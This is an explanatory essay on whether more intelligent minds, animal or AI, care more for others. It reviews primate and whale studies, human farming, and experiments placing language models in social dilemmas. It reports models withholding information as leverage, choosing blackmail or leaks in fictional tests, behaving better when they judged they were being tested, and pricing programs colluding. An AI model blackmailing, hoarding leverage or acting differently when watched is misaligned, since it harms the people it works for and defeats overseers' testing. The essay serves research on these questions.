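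Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make. For example, a highly accurate image-recognition program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. AI did not evolve, and it lacks the needs to move about, find food and mate that we share even with a strange animal like the octopus. They warn that intelligence goes along with sentience and membership of a moral community in humans, but that such correlations "might be absent" in strange intelligences. A correlation between intelligence and concern for others in animals might likewise be absent in AI.

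AI abilities are partly related to one another. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a single component explained about 80% of the variation in language models' scores on a set of standard tests, which is more than the common factor explained among primates. So it can make sense to call one language model more capable than another. But the component was calculated from models' scores on tests written for machines and people, and it can't be used to rank a model against a crow. The differences between AI and animals also make any forecast from animals to AI less certain, including a forecast that AI will be ruthless.

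### Natural selection and training

For this inference, the biggest difference between animals and AI is where their motives come from. If the cooperative breeding hypothesis is right, marmosets evolved their readiness to share food because sharing helped young relatives survive.

A language model learns its behaviour in two main stages. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and each error leads to small changes in the billions of numbers that determine its output. Its developers then have it answer questions and carry out tasks, score the results by human ratings or automatic checks, and adjust the same numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

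In ordinary training of this kind, the model's success does not depend on a partner's welfare. If raters prefer considerate answers, training will make them more common, but an answer that only seems considerate can score just as well, whereas a marmoset's reproductive success depends on infants actually being fed.

Heylighen calls this the difference between the "inherent values" of living things and the "acquired preferences" of AI systems. An AI system therefore has no inherited drive to look after anyone or to dominate them. The nearest animal parallel is probably Belyaev's fox-breeding programme, because developers also select systems for how they behave towards people. This parallel is a reason for developers to select for concern directly, but not a reason to expect that intelligence will produce it.

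The best argument for expecting human-like concern in AI starts with the human writing that models learn to continue. Heylighen gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". Most plausible endings condemn the killing, so a model will usually complete it that way. To predict harder passages, such as a letter to a friend whose child has died, the model must have learned in detail what a caring person would notice and say. Developers can then train it to behave like such a person in every conversation. Perhaps the easiest way for the model to do that reliably is to have something like that person's motives. A more capable model would learn those motives in more detail, so capability and concern might increase together.

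This may turn out to be right, but the concern for others would come from imitating people. If the same system were trained on the writings of an equally clever species whose members cared for nobody outside their own families, it would be just as intelligent but would learn no wider concern. Even with human writing, a more capable model would also be better at imitating a fraudster. If a machine is kind because it learned from kind people, then whether more intelligent animals are kinder is irrelevant.

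Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, accept that more capable current models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but attribute this largely to developers' safety training. They say a capable model that has not had such training, or has had it removed, doesn't show the same agreement. If so, a trend across commercial models may exist partly because the companies building the most capable ones also spend the most on safety.

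### Beyond any animal

Forecasts about superintelligence extend the trend far past the last data point. If 20 species with separate evolutionary histories showed a correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and concern, a straight-line fit would predict that a mind ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would be five above average in concern. The 95% confidence interval for the line at that point would run from about 0.7 to 9.3 standard deviations, even assuming that the relationship stays linear.

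The students in the Warwick experiment used their intelligence to protect a relationship that benefited them. A much more powerful player may gain less from keeping such a relationship, even though it understands the game better, so the link between intelligence and cooperation might weaken.

The game used earlier to test the golden rule shows how this happens. Each player gets 3 points a round for mutual cooperation. A player who cheats gets 5 points once, then *d* points in each later round, after the other player stops cooperating. Cheating gains nothing as long as the chance of another round is at least 2/(5 − *d*).

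| Points per round after cooperation ends (*d*) | Chance of another round needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 or more | no chance short of certainty is enough |

If greater intelligence lets a player do better alone, *d* rises. As intelligence increases, cooperation could first become more common, because players see further ahead, and then less common, because they no longer need each other. All the animals in the data may fall in the range where cooperation is still rising. Someone who expects concern for others to survive beyond that range must be relying on a motive that doesn't depend on getting anything back, such as one that comes from Sutskever's shared circuits or Singer's impartial reasoning.

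### Concern for another species

Nearly all the animal tests measure kindness within a group, which often doesn't extend to outsiders. Chimpanzees comfort members of their own community but sometimes kill members of neighbouring ones. An AI would differ from humans far more than one chimpanzee community differs from another, so the relevant evidence is how intelligent species treat other species.

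Large-brained sea mammals show how much this can vary. Bottlenose dolphins off Scotland have battered harbour porpoises to death without eating them, but humpback whales sometimes drive off killer whales that are hunting. Robert Pitman and colleagues (2017) reviewed 115 encounters between the two species and found that when humpbacks interfered with an attack, 89% of the intended victims were not humpbacks. Most were seals and other sea mammals. The humpbacks may be responding to the sounds of an attack as they would if the victim were a humpback calf. If so, their help to seals is a by-product of caring for their own young.

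Humans are the only species that has gained lasting control over most other large animals, so our record is the closest available precedent. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about nine in ten of them chickens. The number was about 8 billion in 1961. Population growth explains only part of the increase, because the number killed per person also rose, from fewer than three a year to about ten. Alison Mood and colleagues (2023) estimate that fish farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019.

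Most people who eat these animals have nothing against them. They want cheap meat, and people used their intelligence to develop the breeding, feed and machinery that make it cheap. A chicken's ability to suffer hasn't changed since 1961, and scientists now understand it better.

The usual reply is that human concern for animals has also grown. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, the European Union banned bare battery cages for hens in 2012, and British law has recognised octopuses and crabs as sentient since 2022. As far as anyone knows, only humans protect other animals for those animals' own sake when they could benefit from eating them. Ants guard aphids that they could eat, but they get honeydew in return. A defender of the forecast can argue that humans are partway through a change that a wiser species would already have finished.

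Intelligence may have contributed to this change. Average scores on intelligence tests rose through much of the twentieth century, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that better abstract reasoning helped widen people's moral concern. Catharine Gale and colleagues (2007) followed about 8,000 British people and found that those with higher IQs at age ten were more likely to call themselves vegetarian at thirty.

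The effect was small, however. About 4.5% of the sample said they were vegetarian, and a third of those ate fish or chicken. With sex, education and social class held constant, each extra 15 IQ points raised the odds of being vegetarian by 20%, which would increase a 4.5% chance to about 5.3%. Many of the non-vegetarians probably disliked cruelty to animals but did not want to give up meat.

The human record therefore does not justify confidence that an AI would treat people well or that it would treat them badly. People have protected some animals, loved others and raised most of the rest in conditions they would rather not see. An AI with a similar mixture of motives might treat people well when this took little effort. When their interests conflicted with its own, its behavior would depend on how strong its concern for them was, which we cannot infer from the trend among animals.

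### Why the inference comes easily

Many people seem ready to infer goodness from intelligence even without hearing about animals. Myers and Everett tested this in nine preregistered studies with a reported total of 3,895 participants. In several, British adults read about a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated Tom or the machine very high or very low in intelligence. Others read that a pill had raised Tom's intelligence to a superhuman level, or that a breakthrough in machine learning had done the same for OmegaAI.

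People expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral. They might have meant only that it would know more about right and wrong, so in later studies the researchers asked separately about moral competence (such as understanding norms and predicting harm) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help and to be fair). They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

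In one of these studies, the rise in intelligence increased expected moral competence by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for both Tom, a man, and OmegaAI, a machine. It increased expected moral motivation by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Participants therefore drew the stronger conclusion about the machine's motives, although a machine has no evolutionary history that might link its intelligence to concern for others.

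They also trusted the more intelligent machine more. Across the studies, though, greater intelligence sometimes made AI seem more dangerous, sometimes made it seem less dangerous and sometimes made no difference. In the final study, people expected greater intelligence to make the machine both more trustworthy and more dangerous. This is reasonable if they thought a more intelligent machine would probably mean well but could do more damage if it didn't.

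The method may have exaggerated the effect. Participants learned only that OmegaAI's intelligence had changed, and then answered questions about its morality. Some may have assumed their answers were supposed to change too. Others may have assumed that engineers able to build such a machine would also have made it ethical. The descriptions were short and the machine was imaginary, so the answers may not predict how much people would trust a real system with their money or medical care.

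The studies measure what people believe, and the belief could still be true. Myers and Everett worry about what happens if it is true only because of safety training. People who think intelligence itself makes machines good may see less need to fund that training, and the next generation of machines could then be more intelligent but less safe.

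## Whether more capable AI models behave more cooperatively

Researchers can test the forecast directly by giving language models the games that economists give to students, and checking whether the models that do best on tests of knowledge and reasoning also cooperate the most. If greater intelligence always brought more concern for others, they should. In some comparisons they do, but in others the more capable models cooperate less, and how much a model cooperates often seems to depend more on which company trained it than on how capable it is.

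### Reasoning and memory in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. One example is the public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grows, and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who put in nothing.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same language model play this game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round, and the researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 before sharing it out equally. If all seven contribute everything, the pot grows from 140 tokens to 224 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, that one gets about 47 and the others about 27. A player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed,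 so a purely selfish player contributes nothing.

Each round, the players could also choose between two groups with separate pots. In one group, members received extra tokens that they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. People who played a similar game contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more than they rewarded.

The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed the least, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. In one round, it wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

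It isn't clear that reasoning made the models selfish. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the cause could be something else they share, although the company's conventional model GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens. The researchers also ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. That rise is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning made models selfish, though the last figure comes from a single run. The instructions also didn't tell the models what to aim for, so a model trained on problems with one right answer may have treated the game as an exam question and given the textbook solution.

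A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. They varied how many past rounds the players could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or more. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

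Players with a long record of past rounds seem to keep reacting to old conflicts. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented one full of cooperation, the players cooperated much more. Telling the models not to reason step by step often made the decline in cooperation smaller. But thinking ahead helped, as it did for the high-scoring students who cooperated to keep a partner. After the researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of this kind of reasoning, its cooperation with an 80-round memory rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. Nearly all those examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned the decision as well as the reasoning.

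### Help that costs nothing

Players in a public goods game have a selfish reason to hold back. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment without that reason. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete their tasks. Sending a piece had no penalty, and the sender kept the information. The researchers told every copy to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted finished tasks immediately completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

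A group might fall short of this because its members won't help or because they can't organise the work. To tell these causes apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, and the models decided whether to answer them. In the other, software answered every request, and the models only had to ask for the right pieces and hand in their work. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total.

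| Model | Ordinary task | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Answers automated (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

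OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks, which seems to support the paper's title. But the two scored about the same on the test of willingness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were capable and willing to help. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and group output was 0.16. Fisher's method gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.61 to 0.78, so eight models are too few to show whether more capable models tend to cooperate more or less.

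The test of willingness may also measure how well a model handles a large number of messages. In the ordinary task, o3-mini answered about 95% of the requests it received, but it did badly when software made the requests. The software asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, which may have been too many messages for o3-mini, though Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such trouble.

The evidence of unwillingness is better for o3 because of its private notes. About 39% of them contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and one described a piece as "a great bargaining chip". Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans. The researchers also raised output without making the models more intelligent. Paying o3 a small bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a completed task, almost tripled its output. GPT-5-mini's output doubled when they explicitly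 told it to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and hand in finished tasks.

### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much larger comparison that includes more recent models. It covers 25 models from seven developers, tested on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. By comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma only once. The models were much more alike in games that test strategic skill, so differences in skill can't easily explain the wide range in cooperation.

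Affonso reports that a model's developer accounted for more of the variation in cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Part of this difference could be a statistical effect of having more categories. If the 25 scores were random, sorting them into the seven developer categories would account for a quarter of the variation on average, while sorting them into reasoning and conventional models would account for about 4%. The developer is also little help in predicting the scores of OpenAI's models, which ranged from 1.5% to 54%.

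Comparisons between successive generations of models are more convincing. As OpenAI's and Google's models became more capable, their cooperation changed in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time, and its successor GPT-5 Mini only 6%. Over a similar period, the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 28% for Gemini 2.5 and 57% for Gemini 3.

Some of Affonso's results support the idea that intelligence leads to cooperation. Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its four larger models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models. Affonso suggests that larger models can represent more of the cooperative norms in human writing.

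However, the larger models also faced different opponents. Most of the small models played each other as well as fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The nine frontier models (the developers' most advanced) played only the fixed strategies, and only once in each combination of game and opponent. This matters because many models treat their opponents as their opponents treat them. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in under 5% after its opponent had cheated. A model that plays this way would cooperate in about 75% of rounds against an opponent that cooperates in 80%, and in about 40% against one that cooperates in 40%. The gap between Anthropic's small and large models could therefore come entirely from the difference in opponents.

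The last round of a game gives some idea of why a model cooperates, since nobody can punish a player who cheats then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Gemini seems to have cooperated as a means to a higher score. Claude may have cooperated more as an end in itself, or, as Affonso points out, it may just not have applied the reasoning that leads a selfish player to cheat at the end. Both models are highly capable, so capability alone doesn't determine whether a model cooperates in the last round. They and GPT-5.4 were among the newest models compared, and their developers have since released more capable ones.

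### Blackmail and leaks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) included a test of behavior more serious than refusing to share. Models faced fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Each model made 100 decisions, and its safety score was the percentage in which it did neither. The researchers measured capability with one test of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science.

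They then calculated a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two scores. Because a high score means safe behaviour, a positive correlation means that the more capable models tended to blackmail and leak less.

| Models | Number | Rank correlation between capability and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added later | 19 | +0.07 |
| All together | 40 | −0.16 |

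More capable models tended to behave worse in the original group, while there was almost no relationship among the added models. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.85 to 0.09 in the original group and from −0.54 to 0.22 across all forty models. Both intervals include zero, as does the interval for the change in the correlation after the researchers added more models. The correlation was also +0.54 for the first six added models but +0.01 for the other thirteen.

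This instability arises partly because the relationship differs between developers. More capable models were generally safer among OpenAI's eight (+0.59) and Anthropic's five (+0.71), but generally less safe among the five Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba (−0.90). Mistral's four models ranked in exactly the opposite order on safety as on capability (−1.00). Such small groups are unreliable, since four models would fall in exactly the opposite order by chance one time in 24. But if these differences are real, an overall correlation depends partly on how many models come from each company. The mix of companies can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got −0.17 when they chose models from the larger group in the same proportions as the original 21.

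Models of similar capability also behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether users could trick models into helping with harmful requests. More capable models resisted somewhat better, with a correlation of +0.34 across 41 models (interval 0.03 to 0.60). This is the study's most encouraging result for people who expect intelligence to bring good behaviour. But it may partly reflect safety training, which is how Myers and Everett explain the better moral judgements of more capable models.

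### Whether goals become more consistent

Greater capability might change how consistently a model pursues its goals, even if it doesn't make those goals kinder. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of imagined outcomes. The larger models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a single scale of value predicted their choices better.

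Some of these consistent preferences were unpleasant. For example, some models valued people's lives differently depending on which country they lived in. Selfish preferences can be as consistent as generous ones, so this result gives no reason to expect more capable models to care more about others. It also comes from answers to hypothetical questions, which may not predict what a model would do.

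The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that intelligence makes behaviour less consistent. In an informal survey, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had fellow scientists list 60 animals, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five scientists ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals explained each one's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and machines alike, the more intelligent ones were ranked less coherent. He called this the "hot mess" theory and concluded that a superintelligent AI was less likely to pursue one bad goal relentlessly.

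The survey measured impressions, and the scientists disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of the crow's actions because it is cleverer. A comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay criticising the theory, says that his survey question mixed at least two ideas of coherence. One reply to the survey, in the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argues that a powerful agent can harm weaker ones even if it is less coherent. For example, people can destroy an anthill on a building site even though their goals are inconsistent.

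*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on models' mistakes. If a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong answer each time, its error is all bias. If all ten answers are wrong but they differ, part of the error is variance. The paper defines incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, models made less consistent errors when they reasoned longer or took more steps. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

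Their score is a share of the error, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. This model would score as almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever make a mistake and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively.

These results don't contradict Mazeika's, since a model can have stable preferences and still make unpredictable mistakes on hard problems. Coherence affects how reliably a model acts on its motives, so it would make a kind model more dependable but a selfish one more dangerous.

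### Role-play, test recognition and training

The same model can look generous in one experiment and selfish in another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost all its tokens in the public goods game, and it cooperated consistently in several of the games in *The Memory Curse*. In Affonso's games, it cooperated in only 14% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and 22% after its opponent had cheated. The games and instructions differed, but a model with a strong and stable concern for others should behave more consistently than this. Similarly, OpenAI's o3-mini did poorly on the test of willingness to share information but almost never chose blackmail.

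One explanation is that a model imitates the kind of text its prompt resembles. Models are trained on many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma, some written by economists who recommend cheating and others by people who praise trust. A small change in wording could determine which of these a model imitates. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues got similar results from Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini after changing the payoffs and presenting the game as a story, though this check covered only those two models and one kind of game.

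A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, which introduced the blackmail scenarios, Lynch and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so the correlations between capability and safety could make them look safer than they are.

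Developers can also train models directly for the behaviour these experiments measure, just as Belyaev bred foxes for tameness. Once researchers publish a blackmail scenario, a company can teach its next model to handle similar ones. That may be one reason the link between capability and misbehaviour was weaker among the models Wang and colleagues added, although their data don't establish this. A fairer test of intelligence itself, which none of these studies ran, would compare models of different sizes in situations unlike any they had seen, after the same training with no rewards for considerate behaviour.

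Most of the games also measure how AI models treat each other, but the forecast is about how they will treat people. Cooperation between models can harm everyone else, as when two sellers agree to keep their prices high. Affonso points to earlier experiments in which simpler pricing programs learned by trial and error to collude in this way, though nobody had programmed them to.
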